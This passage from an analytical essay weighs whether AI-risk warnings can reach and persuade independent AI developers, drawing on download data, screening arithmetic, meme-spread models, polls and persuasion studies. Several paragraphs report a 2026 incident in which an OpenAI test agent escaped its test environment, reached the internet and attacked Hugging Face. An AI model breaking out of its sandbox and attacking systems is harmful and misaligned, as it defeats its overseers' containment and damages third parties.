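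The number of people who might build advanced AI will grow every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold. It also notes that such projections will probably be too low once a threshold falls far behind the leading models, because developers are less likely to document smaller models publicly. Raising the threshold keeps the list short by dropping the less famous developers, whom a teacher is least likely to know about already.

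Much of the necessary hardware also belongs to others. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest belongs to many companies, governments and universities, nearly all of which use it for ordinary work. The hedge fund High-Flyer would have looked like one of these before it founded DeepSeek.

Compute is least useful for finding independent developers, because most of them adapt existing models instead of training large ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the abilities of leading models reach consumer hardware within a year. According to its text, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from six to twelve months before. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the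 real delay is probably somewhat longer. Nobody can identify a developer with such a card by their compute use, because people use the same card for video games.

### Activity

Independent developers do leave traces, because they publish and download models. Longpre and colleagues obtained the complete download history of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025, when the site offered 1.88 million models. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, to avoid counting automatic processes, and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. A study of popularity can reasonably ignore the other million or so models, which had almost no users, but a search for careless builders would have to include them, because a model with fewer than 200 downloads can still be dangerous.

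Models from people with no listed affiliation rose from 17% of downloads before 2023 to 39% in 2025, while company models fell from about 70% to 37%. Most of the change happened in 2023, after Stable Diffusion gave hobbyists an image generator they could adapt at home. The unaffiliated share has been roughly level since 2024.

These are shares of downloads, not of people, and a few people account for a lot of them. Over the whole period, two personal accounts, Bingsu and lllyasviel, each received more downloads than Facebook's account. The most downloaded model was Bingsu's adetailer, which people use to touch up faces in generated pictures. The typical model downloaded in 2025 was also small, with a median of 406 million parameters. The mean was about 20 billion because a few users downloaded enormous models. So most of this activity poses no threat, and anyone looking for would-be builders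 of advanced AI has to pick them out from people making pictures and sorting text.

The records are also becoming less informative. In 2022, 79% of downloads were of models whose developers made the training data available, but by 2025 the share was about 39%. Nearly a third of downloads in 2025 were of models without a documented licence. An outsider may therefore learn from a public page that a model exists and roughly how large it is, but not what its maker trained it to do. Much of what matters never appears on the site, because someone who downloads a model can alter it and connect it to other software in private.

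Many developers get their models from intermediaries. Groups such as lmstudio-community, which repackage other people's models so that they run on ordinary computers, received over a fifth of recent downloads. Intermediaries are easy to identify, and warnings sent through them may reach builders whom nobody has identified.

### The screening problem

Suppose there are 10 million independent developers, and 100 of them will build something dangerous unless somebody teaches them. Suppose also that a test based on developers' public activity flags 99% of the dangerous builders and clears 99% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the test is far better than any that exists.

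The test flags 99 of the 100 dangerous builders. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless developers, which is 99,999 people. The share of flagged people who are dangerous is

99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1%

or about one in a thousand. Doctors face the same difficulty when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. However good the test, nearly all positive results are false if nearly everybody is healthy.

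Half of the flagged people would be dangerous only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about one in 100,000 harmless developers. A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If two such tests were each 99% accurate, the people flagged by both would include 98 dangerous builders and about 1,000 harmless developers, so roughly one in eleven would be dangerous. But the mistakes would probably be related. A student experimenting with AI agents for a thesis, for example, would look suspicious on both tests.

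These odds would be hopeless for police investigations, but they are better than they look for education, because harmless developers lose little by receiving some safety advice and the test has cut the audience from 10 million to about 100,000. If contacting each person costs a dollar, the campaign costs about $100,000, or $1,000 for each dangerous builder reached. An individual course at $1,000 a head would cost about $100 million, or $1 million for each dangerous builder. Screening can therefore support a cheap message to many people, but not the project-by-project visits that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2001. Even with a cheap message, 999 of every 1,000 recipients would be right to think it was not about them.

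A good test would be hard to build anyway. Designers of a medical test can check it against patients known to have the disease. No independent developer has yet built an AI that caused a global catastrophe, so there are no confirmed cases to learn from, and any test would be based on a theory of what a dangerous builder looks like. If the test correctly classified 90% of dangerous people and 90% of harmless people, which is still optimistic, it would flag a million people, and only about one in 11,000 of them would be dangerous.

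### Why accidental builders are hardest to find

All of this assumes that dangerous builders differ from other developers in some way that a test can detect. Deliberate builders do, because they recruit people, buy computers, write about AGI and ask particular kinds of questions. An accidental builder doesn't intend to build advanced AI, so there is no intention to detect. Someone whose delivery-scheduling program turns out to be far more capable than planned would have looked like any other developer until then.

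If accidental builders look exactly like harmless developers, the test will flag both at the same 1% rate. Suppose that 90 of the 100 dangerous builders are accidental. The test then flags about 10 of the deliberate builders and one of the accidental ones, so it misses 89 of the 100, and it still flags 100,000 harmless people. A better test would help with the accidental builders only if it found a difference between them and everybody else. If a program becomes dangerous only because of a decision its author makes after the test, that difference may not exist when the test takes place.

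Accidental builders can't be identified by their declared aims or computing power either. They declare some other aim, so Fitzgerald and colleagues would have excluded them, and they spend a normal amount on compute for their line of work. Asking builders to come forward would miss them too, because they don't think of themselves as builders of advanced AI and would see no reason to answer.

This undermines the original proposal. If Yudkowsky was right that most of the danger comes from accidental builders, nobody can identify the people whom education could help most. It may be more practical to look for dangerous circumstances than for dangerous people. For example, nobody can predict which programmer will give an AI agent control of its own code, but the programmer's software could detect it when it happens.

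### If only the leading laboratories matter

All of this matters much less if the dangerous systems will come from a few well-known companies, and there is good evidence that they will. The most capable models still come from a small number of laboratories. The 2020 survey missed a great many small projects, but it correctly listed OpenAI and DeepMind among the largest. The person with the gaming card is mostly running a model that a large organisation paid to train, and running it is far easier than building next year's best model.

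A lone hobbyist is unlikely to overtake everyone, because even the best-funded followers in the world depend on the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Following closely lets them learn from the American models' outputs and copy methods that the Americans have already shown to work.

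If only the most advanced systems can cause a catastrophe, a complete list of would-be builders is short and easy to make. This is the case with five builders instead of 1,000 in the coverage formula. The list would have to include DeepSeek and a few others that nobody would have named in 2020. But training a leading model takes thousands of chips and many employees, so most newcomers would be visible before they caught up.

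But if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a disease, the laboratories will reach that level first and others will reach it later. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was that open-weight models trail the best models by 5 to 22 months. On that estimate, the short list stays complete for about that long after the laboratories reach the dangerous level, and then starts to go out of date. That may be enough time for the laboratories and governments to prepare defences. Concentrating on the laboratories makes sense if those defences can be expected to work; otherwise, the independent developers are a concern too.

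Several things could shift the balance towards independent developers. It would shift fastest if a leading laboratory published the parameters of its best model, or if somebody stole them. A leak of methods would shift it more slowly. When the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Part of the laboratories' lead is evidently knowledge, which is much easier to copy than a data centre. If AI systems take over more of the research, a small group may also be able to find the same methods itself.

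Other developments would favour the laboratories. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may use a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years. They could also limit what competitors learn from their models, or keep their best models to themselves for longer. ChinaTalk argues that longer delays before release would probably preserve the American lead, since followers would have less to copy.

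Epoch AI thinks its capability scores could give early warning of a change in the pace of AI progress. In simulations, Epoch could reliably detect a doubling in speed within two to three months. A doubling would soon put each new ability within reach of many more people, though the scores would not show who they were.

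## Why do broadcast warnings lose the competition for attention?

Nobody can list the would-be builders, so a campaigner may have to broadcast a warning and hope they are listening. But programmers have limited attention, and many other people want it too.

### How equal messages become unequal

In 2012 Weng, Flammini, Vespignani and Menczer simulated messages spreading through a social network. *The origin of the criticality in meme popularity distribution on complex networks* (Kim, Park and Yook, 2016) reports that limited attention and competition between messages were enough, without differences in quality, to reproduce the pattern on real networks, where a few messages become hugely popular and most vanish.

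*Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (Gleeson, Ward and colleagues, 2013) simplifies the simulation enough to solve it mathematically. Each user in the model has a screen that holds one message. At each step, the model picks one user at random. With a small probability μ, that user writes a new message and sends it to all their followers. Otherwise, the user forwards the message already on their own screen. Either way, the message replaces what was on the followers' screens.

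Suppose there are N users, each with z followers and each following z other people. At any step, the model has a 1/N chance of picking the person who holds a particular copy of a message, and that person then puts z new copies on other screens. It also has a z/N chance of picking one of the z people whom the holder follows, and that person's message wipes out the copy. So each copy produces z/N new copies per step on average, and has a z/N chance of disappearing. (New messages tilt the balance slightly towards disappearance.)

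A message in this model is like a gambler who enters a fair game with very little money. Such gamblers break even on average, but most soon go broke, while a few have a long run of luck and end up rich.

Among messages that spread widely, the probability that users send a message n times in total is roughly proportional to n^(−3/2), up to a cutoff that rises as new messages become rarer. Messages sent 1,000 times are thus about 1,000 times rarer than those sent ten times. If everyone has ten followers and 1% of actions introduce a new message, the formulas give an average of 100 sends per message, but users send about 35% of messages only once, and the 1.7% sent at least 1,000 times account for about 74% of all sends. A campaign would have to write about 40 equally good warnings to have an even chance that users would send at least one of them 1,000 times or more.

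The same kind of curve, with an exponent close to 1.5, describes how often people repost links on Twitter, watch videos on YouTube, install apps on Facebook and choose baby names. *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* extends the model to users who remember more than one message, and still finds that only a few messages go viral.

Competition only becomes severe once the screens are full. Gleeson and colleagues found that in a version of their model with two messages and many empty screens, each message at first grows exponentially, as if the other did not exist. Once every screen is full, one message can gain only what the other loses, and chance eventually eliminates one of them. AI warnings compete under these crowded conditions, since hardly anyone's screen is empty.

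Gleeson and colleagues concluded that the pattern depends on how unevenly followers are distributed, but Kim and colleagues found much the same exponent on every network they tried, provided that new messages kept arriving and made up less than about a tenth of activity. The disagreement matters little to someone trying to spread a warning, because a few messages get most of the attention either way. The average number of sends per message matters more. It is 1/μ, where μ is the share of activity made up of new messages, so if that share doubles, the average message is sent half as many times.

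These models show that luck alone can give equally good messages very unequal amounts of attention. Quality may still matter, and a dull warning presumably does worse than a vivid one. But a campaigner can't conclude that a warning was bad just because it disappeared, or that the next will spread just because the last one did.

### Large audiences come from large broadcasters

A warning might still reach the builders by passing from person to person. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, checked how often online content spreads this way. They collected about 1.2 billion Twitter posts from July 2011 to June 2012 that linked to popular news, video, picture and petition sites. They traced each post back to the person who had introduced the item by working out whether each post's author had probably got it from someone they followed.

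On average, for every ten people who introduced an item, only three others reposted it. About 99% of all posts came from the person who introduced the item or that person's immediate followers. Only one introduction in 4,000 led to at least 100 posts.

Even the popular items mostly did not spread in long chains. For each item, Goel and colleagues measured the average number of steps between any two people who posted it. If a celebrity posts a picture and 10,000 followers repost it, each follower is one step from the celebrity and two steps from every other follower, so the average is about 2. If each person instead passes the picture on to only a few others, the chains get longer and the average rises. For pictures and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median of these averages was below 3.

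Petitions spread further from person to person. Their median was between 7 and 8, about what three or four generations of sharing would produce. Goel and colleagues suspected that this was because few accounts with huge followings promote petitions, whereas celebrities post a lot of pictures and videos. But even the larger petitions had not spread through noticeably longer chains than the smaller ones. The size of an item's largest single broadcast came closest to consistently explaining its popularity.

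Goel and colleagues also ran simulations in which every item was equally infectious but some users had enormous followings. These reproduced many of the patterns on Twitter, though not the full variety of ways items spread. So a large following, like luck, can make a message popular even if it is no better than its rivals.

The data are old, and many platforms now fill people's feeds with posts from accounts they don't follow, so a message can travel further without anyone reposting it. This may help some warnings, though the platform's software determines which ones.

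A campaigner who wants a large audience should therefore find someone who already has one, but the warning will mostly reach that person's followers. If an actor with 20 million followers posts a warning about AI, it is unlikely to reach a programmer who follows only other programmers.

### What the warnings compete with

For a developer, the strongest competitor is probably other news about AI. A new model or coding tool may change how they work next week, so they have a professional reason to read about it, while a warning about extinction gives them nothing they can use right away. Warnings also compete with messages that contradict them. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, argue that delay would mean more deaths and less wealth, and politicians argue that it would let China win. These arguments are also well funded. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs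 normies* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, says it has raised more than $75 million.

Among the general public, warnings about extinction compete mostly with more immediate problems. Transformer describes an imaginary family in Ohio whose worries about AI don't include extinction. The father worries about AI at his office and about the data centre going up behind the local school, his teenager spends hours on ChatGPT for reasons he doesn't know, and his daughter wants to leave college for a job in construction.

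The Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But respondents ranked AI itself as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

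In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages they had written about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their local representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

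In the October test, people said which messages would get them to act, but they did not rank their concerns about AI. Someone can find extinction extremely worrying without thinking that a petition would help. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as worry about jobs or relationships. People sometimes overstate the test's result, as when Transformer cites Seismic for the claim that existential risk is last on the public's list of AI concerns in every demographic group. Even in the test, existential risk was not last in every group, since people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of the six.

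The results also depend on how well Seismic wrote the messages. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. Three messages about extinction cannot represent every possible warning about it. Still, existential risk did poorly in nearly every group, so bad wording is probably not the only reason.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives. All three effects are familiar from other research, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether they explain reactions to AI warnings. The last reason should apply less to builders than to the public, because a programmer who runs AI agents every day can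 quite easily connect a warning about the kind of agent they run to their own life.

### Do warnings take attention from nearer problems?

If attention is scarce, a successful AI warning may do harm by displacing something more important. Nordmann and Dennett object that concern is scarce, and would rather people directed it at immediate threats than at unlikely futures. Critics of AI companies have since applied a similar argument to AI, saying that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased or misleading systems already in use.

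The objection partly depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone will not regard attention to it as wasted, even if other problems get less attention as a result. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings actually displace nearer concerns.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about present threats such as discrimination. People who saw the catastrophic headlines remained aware of present harms, according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work. Participants consistently gave priority to bias, misinformation and job losses over extinction.

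*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes mocked the fear of extinction as science fiction when she announced the result, so any bias she had was not in favour of the people her results defended.

Search data suggest something similar. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025, when the press was covering the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family linked his death to his conversations with ChatGPT. Publicity about a present harm seems to have made people more curious about the distant risk of extinction.

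But the experiments address only part of the objection. A participant who reads a headline about extinction can keep worrying about discrimination, because nobody makes them choose. A newspaper editor with one front page does have to choose, and so does a legislator with time for one AI bill. Nordmann and Dennett could therefore be right about institutions even if they are wrong about individual readers.

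The experiments are mildly encouraging for educating builders. Hearing about existential risk probably won't make a developer stop caring about privacy or bias. But the results also suggest that a few headlines won't make extinction the developer's main concern.

### The book, the videos and the hack

Warnings about AI became much more prominent in 2025 and 2026. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and Soares toured to promote it. Transformer notes that they had previously spent decades treating persuading the public as a distraction. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley.

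In March, Soares spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, which has perhaps more AI developers than any other city. By Transformer's estimate, the protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. A senator's interest is very useful to someone who wants a law, but a crowd that small does not suggest that the book had started a mass movement.

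Video can reach people who would never read such a book. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, helps people make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Its founder, Akshyae Singh, says the danger is not hard to explain to people without technical training, and that safety researchers have often made it unintelligible.

Campaigners can compare videos by cost per minute watched, but a low cost is less of a bargain if the aim is to reach would-be builders. As an invented example, suppose a video costs one cent per minute watched and one viewer in 10,000 is a would-be builder. Each minute watched by a would-be builder then costs $100. A video that costs 20 cents per minute is the better buy if one in 100 of its viewers is a would-be builder, because each minute watched by a would-be builder then costs $20.

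The largest burst of attention in 2026 came from an accident in July, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Experts partly blamed human error, because OpenAI had not fully isolated the test environment (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, demanded the complete records and challenged OpenAI to provide $100 million in computing resources for his users' cyber defences.

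CBS News' *Cybersecurity expert says OpenAI hack on Hugging Face is "very alarming"* quoted both an expert who was alarmed by the speed and number of the agent's discoveries and members of the public who worried about AI's growing power. CBS was still covering the hack in September, when it published *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

It is harder to tell whether the hack changed public opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys of about 1,300 American adults in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July. The second survey is a good baseline because it ended just before the news broke. YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,559 Americans on 25–27 July, a few days after the news. But the two organizations used different panels and different questions, so a difference between their results could not show whether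 the hack changed opinion. A pollster would have to ask comparable people the same question before and after the news.

Public opinion was also already changing. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans' views of AI were becoming more negative even as they used it more. A June survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries found that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*).

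Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The hack does not explain all of this, since opinion began to worsen before July and much of the concern is about jobs.

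### Do events do more than messages?

Search data suggest that events draw more attention than warnings, though the data end in September 2025, before the hack. Trippenbach and colleagues compared Google searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" over four years. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, and newspapers around the world covered it, but the peak was tiny compared with the later peak for "AI suicide". The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect on searches for "AI extinction".

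Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through all of this and rose noticeably only in late August 2025, with the news about the death of Adam Raine, a teenager. That news seems to have led more people to look up AI regulation than several years of warnings that AI could kill everyone.

Search data have their own problems, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. The data are volatile, and someone who types "AI suicide" may be looking for a news story rather than thinking about policy. A person who already knows what AI extinction means doesn't need to search for it.

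Readers could also picture their own child among those who died, whereas the hack's victim was Hugging Face, a company that most people had never heard of. Programmers know the company well, so they may have taken the hack more personally than the public did.

Trippenbach and colleagues make a related point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed public attitudes. No full nuclear war had happened, but viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of them remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. People who heard warnings about AI had no comparable memory. The hack gives them a small one, because campaigners can now point to an agent that did escape from a test instead of asking people to imagine it.

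Most people learn about events from broadcasts, just as they do about warnings. But after a large event, many news organisations broadcast the same story at once, and the company responsible may confirm it. A campaigner with a book can rarely arrange that kind of coverage or confirmation.

This attention tends to be brief. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* found that the most popular topics peak no higher than they used to, but interest in them rises and falls faster, and people move on to new topics more often. A campaigner therefore has less time after each event to explain what it means. The continued coverage of the hack in September suggests that the story lasted longer than most, though a journalist may return to a story after most readers have stopped following it.

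### Why public attention says little about builders

*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* estimates how many Americans have heard that AI might cause human extinction. The method may miss people who have heard the claim but consider other dangers more likely, although the paper's author doubts this makes much difference.

Suppose that would-be builders are as well informed as everybody else, so that 24% of them know about the risk, and that this knowledge stops everyone who has it from doing anything unsafe. In the crowd of 1,000 builders, where each would otherwise have a 1% chance of making an unsafe attempt, the chance of at least one such attempt is still over 99.9%. Raising public awareness from 10% to 24% would be a great success for a political campaign, but it would barely change that chance.

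Builders are probably better informed than the public, but an ordinary poll can't show by how much. If 1% of American adults build or modify AI systems, a survey of 1,320 people includes about 13 of them. Any percentage based on 13 people could be wrong by more than 25 points. If the builders who matter are 100 people nobody can identify, the survey will almost certainly include none of them.

A message can also reach many builders without reaching the public. For years, people in AI safety mostly wrote long, technical blog posts and talked privately with researchers, executives and officials. They often avoided publicity because they feared it might start a race to build superintelligence. A blog post might have had only a few thousand readers, but many of them worked in AI, so it may have reached more builders than a celebrity's post with a far larger audience.

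Broadcast warnings also reach people whom campaigners would rather not reach. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer reports that the man had written online about existential risk from AI. PauseAI, whose public chat server he had used, condemned the attack. Someone who writes a newspaper essay never meets most of its readers, and so has little chance to notice a troubled one and talk to them, as a teacher can with a student.

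The attack on Hugging Face also made it easy for independent developers to assume that the warning was meant for somebody else. The agent was OpenAI's and escaped from the company's own tests, so a developer could conclude that large laboratories need better test environments, and then continue to run their own agent with full internet access.

Broadcast warnings do occasionally reach would-be builders of AI. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the fear of uncontrollable AI from specialist blogs to the *New York Times* bestseller list. Some of the people who took it seriously had the money and skill to build advanced AI, and according to Transformer, the book was part of the reason they founded OpenAI.

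## When builders hear the warning, does it persuade them?

A builder who hears a warning may not believe it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how much one warning changed an audience's views. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align with human values than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

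Before and after the event, listeners chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, if companies went largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, although 54 of the 89 did not change their answers.

| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down |
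|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. Of those who had heard a little, 60% moved up and none moved down, while 20% of the experts moved down and none moved up. This is weak evidence that the warning works on newcomers but backfires on experts, because only two experts changed their answers. If each was equally likely to move either way, there was a one in four chance that both would move down.

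The word "expert" is also misleading. Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had heard about the arguments for existential risk, not whether they could build AI. A campaigner who had never written a program could therefore count as an expert, and a machine-learning engineer could have heard only a little.

The audience was unusual too, with a median estimate of about 50% before the talk. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median answer to a slightly different question was 5%. The study of the talk had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Nobody surveyed the listeners again a month later. Soares co-wrote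 both the book and the study.

Nine of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them, which is still unlikely to be chance. A talk can probably raise estimates, at least briefly, among people who are new to the subject and willing to spend an evening on it, but most builders don't fit that description.

### Do doubters know less?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a group closer to the people who build AI. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) All 111 respondents had machine-learning training or experience, and about two-thirds were academics. Field asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

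One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. It is a basic reason for thinking that an AI could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a dangerous goal. But 63% of respondents had never heard the term or had only heard of it.

Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Of those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

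Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, teaching builders should work. But familiarity and worry would also be correlated if people who find the subject silly don't read about it, and then a voluntary course would mostly attract people who already agree. The same correlation would appear if worried people take jobs in safety and learn the vocabulary there. Ten of the respondents were safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they may account for some of the correlation.

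The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated is weak in any case. It was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation). 77% of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and familiarity had almost no relation to whether they thought so. Since 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, because even an unlikely catastrophe can warrant concern.

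Field's survey included a small experiment on whether information changes beliefs. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages: an essay on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, and the passages had similar effects. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading for under five minutes also doesn't make anyone familiar with a field. The result should discourage anyone who hopes to convert engineers with a good excerpt, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a proper course.

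### What an hour of conversation did

Longer conversations may be more persuasive. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Gates presented them with the main arguments, including that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous.

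At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 researchers accepted that argument, and 30 of those 55 had not heard of alignment before. Researchers who had heard of it were only slightly more likely to accept the argument. So many people agreed once somebody explained the problem to them, even if they had not read about it. But 40 researchers never accepted the argument even though Gates had just told them about it, so they must have had some reason for doubting it other than not having heard it.

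Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the best evidence that a warning can have a lasting effect on technical people, but the researchers were judging their own beliefs, there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect could be as small as remembering the argument.

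Even this success rate would barely reduce the risk if there were many builders. Suppose somebody could interview every builder, and every lasting effect meant persuading a builder not to go ahead unsafely. With five laboratories that each have a 20% chance of going ahead unsafely, the chance that at least one does would fall from 67% to about 40%. With 1,000 builders at 1% each, that chance would stay above 99%.

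### Which warnings researchers like

Gates also studied which introductions to AI safety suited this audience. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), 28 randomly selected conference authors each read or watched eight pieces and rated how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. The favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Gates's own talk about the interviews came second. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power came last, though both were popular among people already worried about AI.

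The researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. This suggests that a warning for builders should start from an experiment on a current system and come from someone who has trained one.

But the ratings measured whether people liked the pieces, not whether the pieces changed their minds. A commenter noted that the best-liked pieces put less emphasis on existential risk, while the two lowest-rated ones addressed it most directly. Steinhardt may have explained the problem better, or his readers may have had less to object to. If campaigners keep softening a warning until engineers like it, they may only persuade them that AI systems should be reliable, which the engineers already believed.

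### What AI researchers believe now

Since those interviews, AI researchers have come to expect powerful AI sooner. AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed them since 2016, published its newest large survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and analysed answers from 1,580 people. They answered in December 2024, a year and a half before the hack of Hugging Face.

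The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The median doubled partly because respondents tend to answer in round numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a small shift in opinion could have brought the median below 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. About a quarter of respondents gave their own field at least a 25% chance of causing such an outcome.

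Only about one in ten of the people invited to take the 2023 survey replied, and some refused for a reason that could bias the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear existential risk. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. The survey also probably included too few people from the leading laboratories, which publish less than they used to. Their staff may be more or less worried than academics, but they matter more to anyone trying to teach builders.

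Researchers also answer differently when the question is open-ended. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) contrasts the AI Impacts results with a University College London survey that let researchers describe their worries in their own words. People asked what worries them about AI tend to mention misinformation, job losses and surveillance. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone can put a 10% chance on extinction and still think of misinformation first. But a developer who estimates the risk of extinction only when a surveyor asks probably isn't thinking about that risk while connecting an agent to the internet.

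In a newer and much smaller poll, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly four in ten wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. Yet almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while 29% expected it to be bad. With 103 respondents, sampling error alone could put each of these percentages off by nearly ten points.

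### The sceptics' reasons

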